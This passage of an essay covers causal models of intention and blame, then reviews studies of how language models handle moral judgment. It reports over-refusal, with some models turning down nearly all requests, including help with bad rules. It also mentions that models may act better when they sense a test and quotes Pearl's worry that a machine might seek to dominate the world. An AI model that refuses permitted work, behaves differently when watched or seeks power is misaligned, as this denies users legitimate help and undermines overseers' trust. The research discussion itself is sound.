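In the loop variant, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically consider pulling the lever less acceptable here. If the model has one variable for the man's death and his death stops the trolley, fixing his death also saves the five. Leaving the lever alone then scores −1, no worse than pulling it, so she intended to kill him. But if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his dying, fixing only his death doesn't stop the trolley,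 so she intended to hit him but not to kill him.

A defence lawyer could exploit this by adding a variable between a bomb's explosion and the deaths of the people beside it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using one variable for both events when the agent can't imagine one without the other, such as hitting a man without killing him. This seems right, but someone still has to judge what the agent could imagine.

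The riflemen's problem also arises when a person has two motives. In another of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He wants both dead, and would plant the bomb to kill either one even if the other were going to die anyway. Testing one death at a time therefore implies that he intended neither. Their full definition avoids this by holding both deaths fixed at once, just as Halpern's 2015 definition treats the two shots as a single cause.

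### Pearl on regret, free will and evil

Pearl hoped that machines would apply this kind of reasoning to themselves. He and Mackenzie discussed the idea in *The Book of Why*. A machine would use its causal model to work out what another action would have led to, and compare this with the actual result. This would give it a basis for regret and responsibility. (Regret here has its everyday sense of wishing one had acted otherwise, not the decision-theoretic one.)

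Pearl also takes a practical view of free will. He told Quanta Magazine that evolution gave people the sensation of free will, so it evidently serves some computational function. In AI Podcast Clips' *Judea Pearl*, he illustrates what that function might be with a team of soccer-playing robots. A coach who tells a player "you should have passed the ball" doesn't know the player's software, but the player does, and can adjust the right part of it. The robots would need a rough model of themselves for this to work. Pearl asks whether robots that communicated this way would play better soccer. That is a good test of whether such remarks are useful, though a determinist could accept a positive result without believing in free will.

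Pearl defines evil as the belief that one's own greed or grievance outranks the norms of society. He compares compassion to one of the software modules that normally hold people back. But a slave who escaped because of a grievance also put it above his society's norms, and he wasn't evil. The definition works only if the norms are good, and a causal model doesn't establish that they are.

Regret has the same limitation. A burglar who left fingerprints may wish he had worn gloves. He has correctly compared what he did with what he could have done, and the lesson will make him harder to catch. Such comparisons help an agent pursue its goals more effectively, whatever those goals are.

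By 2023, Pearl was less confident about where this would lead. When Mackenzie asked whether he still thought regret could equip a machine to make ethical judgments, Pearl said he expected regret and responsibility to be part of general AI, but added, "Where it will go, I don't know." However well people programmed its sense of responsibility, he said, a machine might try dominating the world, decide that it was fun, and continue. He used to compare the risk to raising teenagers, who usually turn out well with education, but this no longer reassured him because the machines would think vastly faster than the people raising them.

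### Which outcomes matter

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case do not by themselves entail what anyone ought to do. In the earlier drug example, for instance, the recovery rates of the severe cases were consistent with both a drug that rescues 10% of patients and harms nobody and one that rescues 50% and prevents another 40% from recovering.

Someone who cares only about the number of recoveries will recommend the drug either way. Someone who thinks it is worse to harm a patient than to fail to help one may refuse to prescribe it in the second case. Pharmacologists could discover which kind of drug it is, but not whether rescuing 50 patients justifies harming 40. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions also take the agent's values as an input. In one version of Louis's story, he gets 100 units of value from Rufus's death, and the calculation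 includes no test of whether he should value it.

Causal knowledge can settle many moral disagreements, because people who argue about a policy often want the same results but disagree about what would produce them.

### How norms influence causal judgments

People's judgments about who caused a harm can depend on their values, though the discussion so far has assumed that we can establish the cause first and then apply our values. In an experiment from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), a receptionist keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants may take and professors may not. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. People agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

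If either of them had left a pen, the receptionist could have written her message. Both acts therefore pass the but-for test, and both have a degree of responsibility of 1. The obvious difference is that only the professor broke a rule.

One explanation, which Knobe describes in a later article, is that people try to think about causes as scientists do but let other considerations interfere. If so, a machine should not copy them. According to *Two types of typicality*, however, people who say that someone "caused" an outcome usually mean something closer to "is responsible for it". On that view, the participants made no mistake, because they were answering a partly moral question.

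Halpern and Hitchcock take a position between these in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They regard a causal model's equations as objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, because experiments could in principle test the equations. Judgments about the actual cause also depend on how we rank possible situations from more to less normal, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. We prefer causes whose absence would have made the situation more normal. We pick the professor because the situation would have been more normal if he had obeyed the rule, whereas it isn't unusual for an assistant to take a pen.

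The ranking also helps with failures to act. If a neighbour's flowers die in hot weather, anyone in town could have saved them by watering them, but we blame only the person who had promised to.

Judging causes this way makes sense if the purpose is to find out where to intervene, as Hitchcock and Knobe have argued. Reminding the professor about the rule would solve the receptionist's problem without stopping the assistants from getting pens. But *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that the modeller can make any claim about an actual cause false by choosing a suitable ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people can defend and criticise rankings on rational grounds, as lawyers do.

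Norms may not be the only reason that blame does not always match but-for causation. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, people estimated a 15% chance that a victim would still have died without agent A, and a 23% chance without agent B. They therefore considered A more necessary for the death, yet they tended to call B more of a cause and to blame him more.

A language model learns the word "cause" from people who use it in these ways, and it may learn their prejudices too. Mark Alicke found in experiments that people are more likely to say someone caused a bad outcome if they already think badly of that person. To find out whether a model understands the causal structure, it is better to ask whether there would have been a pen if the assistant hadn't taken one than to ask who caused the shortage.

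### Reasoning, concern and accountability

Even if a machine got all of this right and weighed harms in a way that most people would accept, philosophers would still disagree about whether it was making moral judgments.

Those who think sound reasoning is enough can argue that a moral judgment is a conclusion supported by reasons. Like a mathematical proof, it is good or bad whoever produces it. Immanuel Kant described a man so weighed down by his own troubles that he feels no sympathy for anyone, but who helps others because he recognises a duty to. Kant thought such an act had more moral worth than kindness that comes naturally. Feelings can also distort a verdict. In experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, people were readier to accept diverting a trolley onto a stranger if the person it would save was the agent's brother. (Others would call that loyalty rather than distortion.)

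On the opposing view, someone who can say which acts are wrong but doesn't care whether anyone suffers has only an outsider's knowledge of morality. He knows that other people treat suffering as a reason not to do something, but it isn't a reason for him. Concern also leads people to notice harm that nobody has asked them about. Pearl calls cause and effect a "necessary component" of an ethical machine, and adds that the machine must empathise, by imagining that other people suffer as it does. But this kind of empathy isn't the same as concern, because a torturer also needs an accurate model of pain. A defender of reasoning can reply that engineers could train a system to look for overlooked harms without giving it feelings.

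Judging that one ought to do something may also include being at least somewhat inclined to do it. If a man says that lying is wrong but lies cheerfully whenever it benefits him, we doubt that he believes what he says. Depression is a difficulty for this view, because a depressed person may sincerely judge that she ought to visit a sick friend and feel no inclination to go. Motivation is easier to test than concern, since researchers can compare an agent's verdicts with what it does when it faces the same choice itself.

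Other philosophers emphasise that people who blame each other must also answer for their own conduct, including their judgments. A judge who gets a case wrong may have to explain herself, face an appeal or resign, whereas a machine has nothing comparable to lose. Freire and colleagues call a system an "agentic tool" if it pursues goals with some autonomy but its objectives and limits depend on human design and use. They don't presuppose that such a system is morally responsible. If it gave a bad verdict, the people who built it or relied on it would have to answer for that verdict.

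This is a strong reason not to let a machine pass sentence on anyone, but a weaker reason to deny that it can judge. Someone who overhears strangers quarrelling may be right about who was to blame, even though she will never have to answer for her opinion.

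## How current models perform on moral judgment

Researchers have no accepted test of whether a machine cares about anyone, but they can test whether its moral verdicts depend on the right facts. Suppose a man sprays his hedge with weedkiller and the neighbour's dog falls ill. How much we blame him depends on whether the spray caused the illness, what he could have foreseen and what he intended. A researcher can write versions of the story that separate these:

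| Version | Did the spray make the dog ill? | Blame for the illness |
|---|---|---|
| The spray never reached the dog, which had eaten chocolate | No | None |
| The dog came through a gap that nobody knew about | Yes | Little or none |
| The label said to keep animals away, and he hadn't read it | Yes | Some |
| He wanted to be rid of the dog | Yes | A lot |

A model that blames him equally in every version is probably just reacting to the sick dog.

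### Cause, foresight and intention

In 2023 Allen Nie and colleagues built MoCa, a collection of stories from 24 cognitive science papers. They labelled each story with the factors the original experimenters had varied, such as whether someone broke a norm or could have avoided the harm. Overall, newer models agreed with people's answers more than older models did, but they weighed the individual factors quite differently from people.

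A model can give the same answers as people while weighing the factors differently. Suppose people add 40 points of blame if someone intended a harm and 10 if he could have avoided it, while a model adds 10 for intent and 40 for avoidability. Both add 50 points when the harm was intentional and avoidable, and none when it was neither. Their judgments differ only in stories where one factor is present without the other.

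*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates the steps further. It uses different tasks for responsibility and blame, because an excuse can reduce blame while the person remains responsible. It also labels the intermediate judgments about causation, mental states and control, which can help locate a mistake. If a model blames the man in the second version of the dog story, it may have inferred that he knew about the gap, or inferred that he didn't but failed to apply the excuse.

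*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models and people about patients whose own behaviour had harmed their health. It found no significant difference between models and people in whether they held the patients responsible for that behaviour. Both also held a patient less responsible if he had stopped after the diagnosis. But when the question used the word "fault" instead of "responsibility" for the same scenario, the models became much less willing to assign it, while people showed no comparable change. Developers may have trained the models to avoid seeming to blame sick people, in which case the wording affected the models' answers more than the facts did.

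### Performance and competence

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" in *Nature*. They argue that current tests measure moral performance, which is whether a model gives acceptable verdicts. The tests don't establish moral competence, which also requires the model to base those verdicts on the morally relevant considerations.

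The difference matters in practice because nobody can test a system in every situation it will face. Anyone who wants to use one to allocate organs for transplant needs some reason to expect good decisions in new cases. Haas and colleagues think competence would be the best such reason, and they don't require a system to have feelings to count as competent. Freire and colleagues point out that if competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it.

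The distinction between competence and performance comes from Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. A fluent speaker can make a slip of the tongue, and a tourist can recite a perfect sentence from a phrasebook without knowing the language. Haas and colleagues mostly worry that models give correct moral answers without understanding them, but some of their critics think that current tests make slips look like a lack of competence.

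Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties. One is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning it has read, which they call the facsimile problem. Models have read the standard dilemmas and much of the commentary on them, so the roadmap recommends new cases designed to mislead an imitator. In its example, reported in Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child would be the son's biological half-sibling, which sounds like incest, but nobody has committed incest. A model that condemns the arrangement as incest is probably matching words. (Now that the case is in *Nature*, future models may have read about that too.)

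The next difficulty is that many considerations interact. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose varying the relevant and irrelevant details in each question to check that only the relevant ones affect the model's verdict. They also propose repeating questions in different formats, because in one study models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a short reply.

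The last difficulty is that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write evaluations for particular cultures, since they don't think a clever test can solve the problem. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that, on real dilemmas, models agreed with people when most people agreed with each other, but did not capture the range of opinion when people were divided. The models also relied on a narrower set of values. If 60% of people think a woman should report her brother to the police and 40% think she shouldn't, a model that always answers "report him" matches the majority but conceals a serious disagreement. That is a fault in a model presented as describing public opinion. It is less obviously a fault when someone asks the model for its own verdict, since people usually give only one verdict too.

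### Labels that reverse an answer

Merely relabelling the options in a moral dilemma can reverse a language model's preferences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study in which language models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the preferences of LLaMa2-7B-chat almost entirely reversed on nine dimensions, including age, sex and obedience to traffic laws.

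With the new labels, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. This habit can look like a moral preference if the options are unbalanced. For example, if option (B) spares the younger people in 60% of the questions, a model that always answers "(B)" will appear to favor the young, even though its answers don't depend on who is involved. Oh and Demberg found such an imbalance in the earlier study's questions. When they removed it, some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions.

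LLaMa2-7B-chat is a small model from 2023, so its reversals are weak evidence about current systems. But small changes to the prompt also altered the preferences of the other models that Oh and Demberg tested. When one option was clearly right, accuracy stayed high under the same kinds of change, so the instability mainly affected hard choices.

### Noticing what matters

A model has to identify which facts of a case matter before it can weigh them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared how six models, lay people and philosophers identified the morally relevant features of a case, connected them to reasons, and argued for a conclusion. On standard cases the models generally did better than the lay people, but several did worse when the relevant features were mixed in with irrelevant details. Lazar, who co-wrote the study, calls it a "baby eval" in *Are Frontier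 Models Good at Ethics?* because it had only twelve cases.

The same group later reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added an emotional short story, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat history as a distraction. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content of the lists remained much the same, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of texts.

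This method needs no answer key, so it is easy to repeat with new models. But a model that responded to every case with "harm, fairness and honesty" would also get a perfect score for stability. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that the original lists are good. The program that compares meanings may also miss small differences in wording that can decide a case, such as the difference between "she had agreed to it" and "she had not agreed to it". Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it badly.

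However, a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, from which Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories, found that distractors of this kind shifted moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly unambiguous scenarios. Both findings could be right, because a model could list the same considerations with and without a sad story in the prompt but weigh them differently when asked for a verdict.

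### The dispute over MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) evaluates models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. For the benchmark, 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, averaging 23 criteria each. A criterion might require an answer to identify who could be hurt, or to explain how two considerations interact. Each criterion is weighted by importance, and some, such as giving illegal or harmful advice, count against an answer. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

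The best models received about 70% of the available marks. *MoReBench* concludes that their moral reasoning is lacking, and that neither a model's size nor its results in maths and coding predict its score. But 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. In a small comparison in *MoReBench*, two groups of experts wrote high-quality analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the cases and averaged only 53% and 55%. The models answered different cases, and longer answers can satisfy more criteria, so this doesn't show that models reason better than philosophers, but it is a good reason not to treat 70% as a failure.

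In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the comparison was unfair because the experts had written rubrics while the models had written essays. They asked models to write rubrics too, and checked in 100 cases how much of the experts' content the models' rubrics contained.

| | Score of the model's essay | Expert content in the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
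| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have most of the moral knowledge they need. They may be right, but the test doesn't measure much of what distinguishes good moral reasoning from bad, since Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on it. A long list of general considerations, such as consent, harm and fairness, would match many of the experts' criteria in almost any dilemma. A useful control would be to compare the experts' criteria for each case with a rubric that the same model wrote for a different case. If the mismatched rubrics still captured 70% of the experts' content, a score of 89% would be much less impressive.

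Essay scores separate strong models from weak ones more clearly than the rubric results do. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, while writing an essay also requires organising that knowledge into an argument. The rubric results are good evidence that a model's essay can omit a consideration the model could have identified, but weaker evidence that the model can weigh considerations against each other.

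Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s own rule about generality. Rewriting them to comply raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Some of the original criteria were presumably too narrow, but general criteria are also easier to satisfy, which may explain part of the gain.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, object to both kinds of list. A model can mention a consideration without using it in the argument. It can also treat harm as important without working out what follows, which depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian would add up everyone's harms, while a Kantian would refuse to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total. Kierans and colleagues want tests of whether a model can derive a verdict from a stated principle. The same group, RIET Lab, tried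 this on twelve frontier models with a small benchmark. The scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that the required format and the framing of the task accounted for much of this.

### Sophisticated language and simple choices

A model's reasons should also fit its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. They sorted more than 600 responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and laws, and those at the top about abstract principles such as human rights.

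The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of people's. Model size and prompting made little difference. Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to sound morally mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

Stated reasoning and choices were broadly aligned for most models, with an overall association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage arguments for choices that seemed to belong to lower stages. This mismatch was smallest in the large models trained to reason.

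Even that mismatch is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people can make the same choice for different reasons. A man might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he respects the chemist's rights. The comparison with people is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because models learn from books and essays and their developers reward thoughtful answers. They could therefore use the language of principle whether or not they had gone through Kohlberg's stages.

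### Do the verdicts form a policy?

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) test whether a model's choices follow any consistent policy, without deciding which verdicts are right. In one of their three simulations, the model monitors a factory and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act immediately.

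They rewrote each scenario in five ways that preserved the relevant facts, and raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a school. A coherent agent should meet four conditions:

- Rewording the scenario does not change its choice (stability).
- As the stakes rise, it may change its choice but doesn't go back and forth (monotonicity).
- It doesn't choose as if by coin toss (decisiveness).
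- If everyone affected and everyone in authority wants the same action, it takes that action (Pareto viability).

The last condition is essential because an agent that always waited for permission would pass the other three, but would keep waiting after the manager had authorised it to stop the leak.

None of the nine frontier models was coherent in all three simulations, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. With the stakes held constant, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points.

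That figure is the largest from 135 combinations of model, scenario and level, so it isn't typical. A sensible agent could also produce a large shift close to its threshold. For example, an agent that intervenes whenever it thinks serious harm is more likely than not will change its choice if one wording leads it to estimate 49% and another 51%. But it should be stable at most other levels. The results are a good reason not to trust a test that uses only one wording. Libert and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that alignment can meaningfully apply to, since a model could still behave reliably in some settings.

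### Ranking moral wrongs

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of consistency, called transitivity. If a model rates physical harm as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disobedience, it should also rate physical harm as worse than disobedience. Otherwise, no ranking of the three wrongs could explain the model's choices.

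Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of moral violations, drawn from seven kinds, and asked which was worse. Each model answered six blocks of questions at different levels of severity, with the options in both orders, giving 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in total. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. It followed that ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

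The majority choices fit a ranking in 36 of 60 sets, far more than expected by chance. Seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) possible patterns of majority choices, and only 7! (5,040) of them fit a ranking. Random choices would therefore fit a ranking in about one set in 400. But a ranking doesn't necessarily reflect moral judgment. If the same kinds of violation tended to come first in the pairs, a model that favoured the first option could also produce a ranking, and reversing the order of the options would reverse that ranking.

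The order of the two options mattered a great deal. Swapping them changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, but Grok's ranking in one block almost completely reversed.

Averaging concealed all this. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's answers, four of the five models had an orderly ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much like people's. An invented example with three violations shows how this can happen:

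| | A judged worse than B | B judged worse than C | A judged worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Options swapped | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, the model rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which forms a cycle. In the second row, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. But the averages form a consistent ranking: A, then B, then C.

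The five models had to answer without reasoning first, and might be more consistent if they could deliberate. Lazar and two colleagues found a related problem using statements that differ only in degree, such as saving ten people or a hundred. Models put these in the right order about 97% of the time. But when they had to compare each statement with an unrelated one, even the best models scored only 70% to 80% for coherence. So a model can rank two outcomes correctly and still make other choices that are inconsistent with that ranking.

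### From judging to acting

Lazar separates analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is acting on them. People can have one without the other. An ethics professor may cheat on his taxes, and a kind neighbour may be unable to explain why anyone should be kind. Nearly all the tests described so far measure analytical competence, because the model only has to say what someone should do.

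*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* looked for a difference between models' moral judgments and their conduct in healthcare. Models held patients responsible for harmful behaviour about as much as people did, but did not act on that assessment when allocating care. This could be a failure to follow through or a moral position. Many doctors would say that a heavy drinker is partly responsible for his liver disease and should still have the same chance of treatment. The models also allocated care only by answering questions, so the study compares two kinds of judgment rather than judgment and conduct.

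Helping or refusing to help a user is a small but real action. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and included other requests that a model should refuse. According to Lazar, the GPT models refused nearly all kinds of request at similar, high rates. Grok rarely refused, even when the request was obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing requests to get round bad rules from requests they should refuse. Testing both kinds matters because a model that always refuses would look responsible if researchers tested only harmful requests. Researchers could also ask the GPT models, in separate conversations, whether each rule deserved to be obeyed, to find out whether they failed to recognise bad rules or recognised them and enforced them anyway.

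The simulations by Libert and colleagues are closer to an agent's work, but each ends after one decision. In longer tasks, an agent may have to notice a moral problem that nobody has mentioned while working on something else. Testing conduct is also difficult because a model may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested.

### Results that would support competence

Good evidence of competence would have to rule out the shortcuts each of these tests leaves open. Researchers could write several hundred new cases like the dog and the hedge, using facts that don't resemble any famous dilemma. Each case would have one version with a relevant change, such as a warning on the label, and another with an irrelevant change of about the same length, such as the height of the hedge. A competent model's verdict should change in the first version and stay the same in the second, whether it picks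 from a list or writes freely. Kilov and colleagues tested only irrelevant changes, and only their effect on the features a model lists, so a model could pass their test and fail this one.

The model's explanations should also predict its verdicts. If its explanation for blaming the man is that he ignored a warning, its verdict should be less harsh when the warning is removed. If it isn't, the warning was not the reason for the verdict. Researchers with access to the network could also adapt the experiment suggested earlier for the soft drink problem by reversing the model's internal representation of whether the man knew about the danger and checking whether its verdict changes to match.

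To allow for different moral standards, researchers could tell the model that one village makes people pay for any harm they cause to animals, while another makes them pay only if they were careless. The model should then give different verdicts for the two villages if the man was careful, but the same verdict if he was careless. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar recommend testing whether researchers can steer a model between standards like this, as well as whether its judgments are consistent.

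Finally, researchers could put the same model in charge of a garden sprayer, with a camera and instructions to finish by noon. If the model had said that a person should stop spraying when a dog appears, it should stop too, without anyone asking it a moral question. Success would be evidence of competence only in fairly similar situations. Libert and colleagues found that doing well in one scenario did not predict doing well in another, so a model that passed the sprayer test would still need separate tests before it helped to allocate organs. Researchers should also give the verdict tests to people, because people's moral choices also change with framing and the order of the options.
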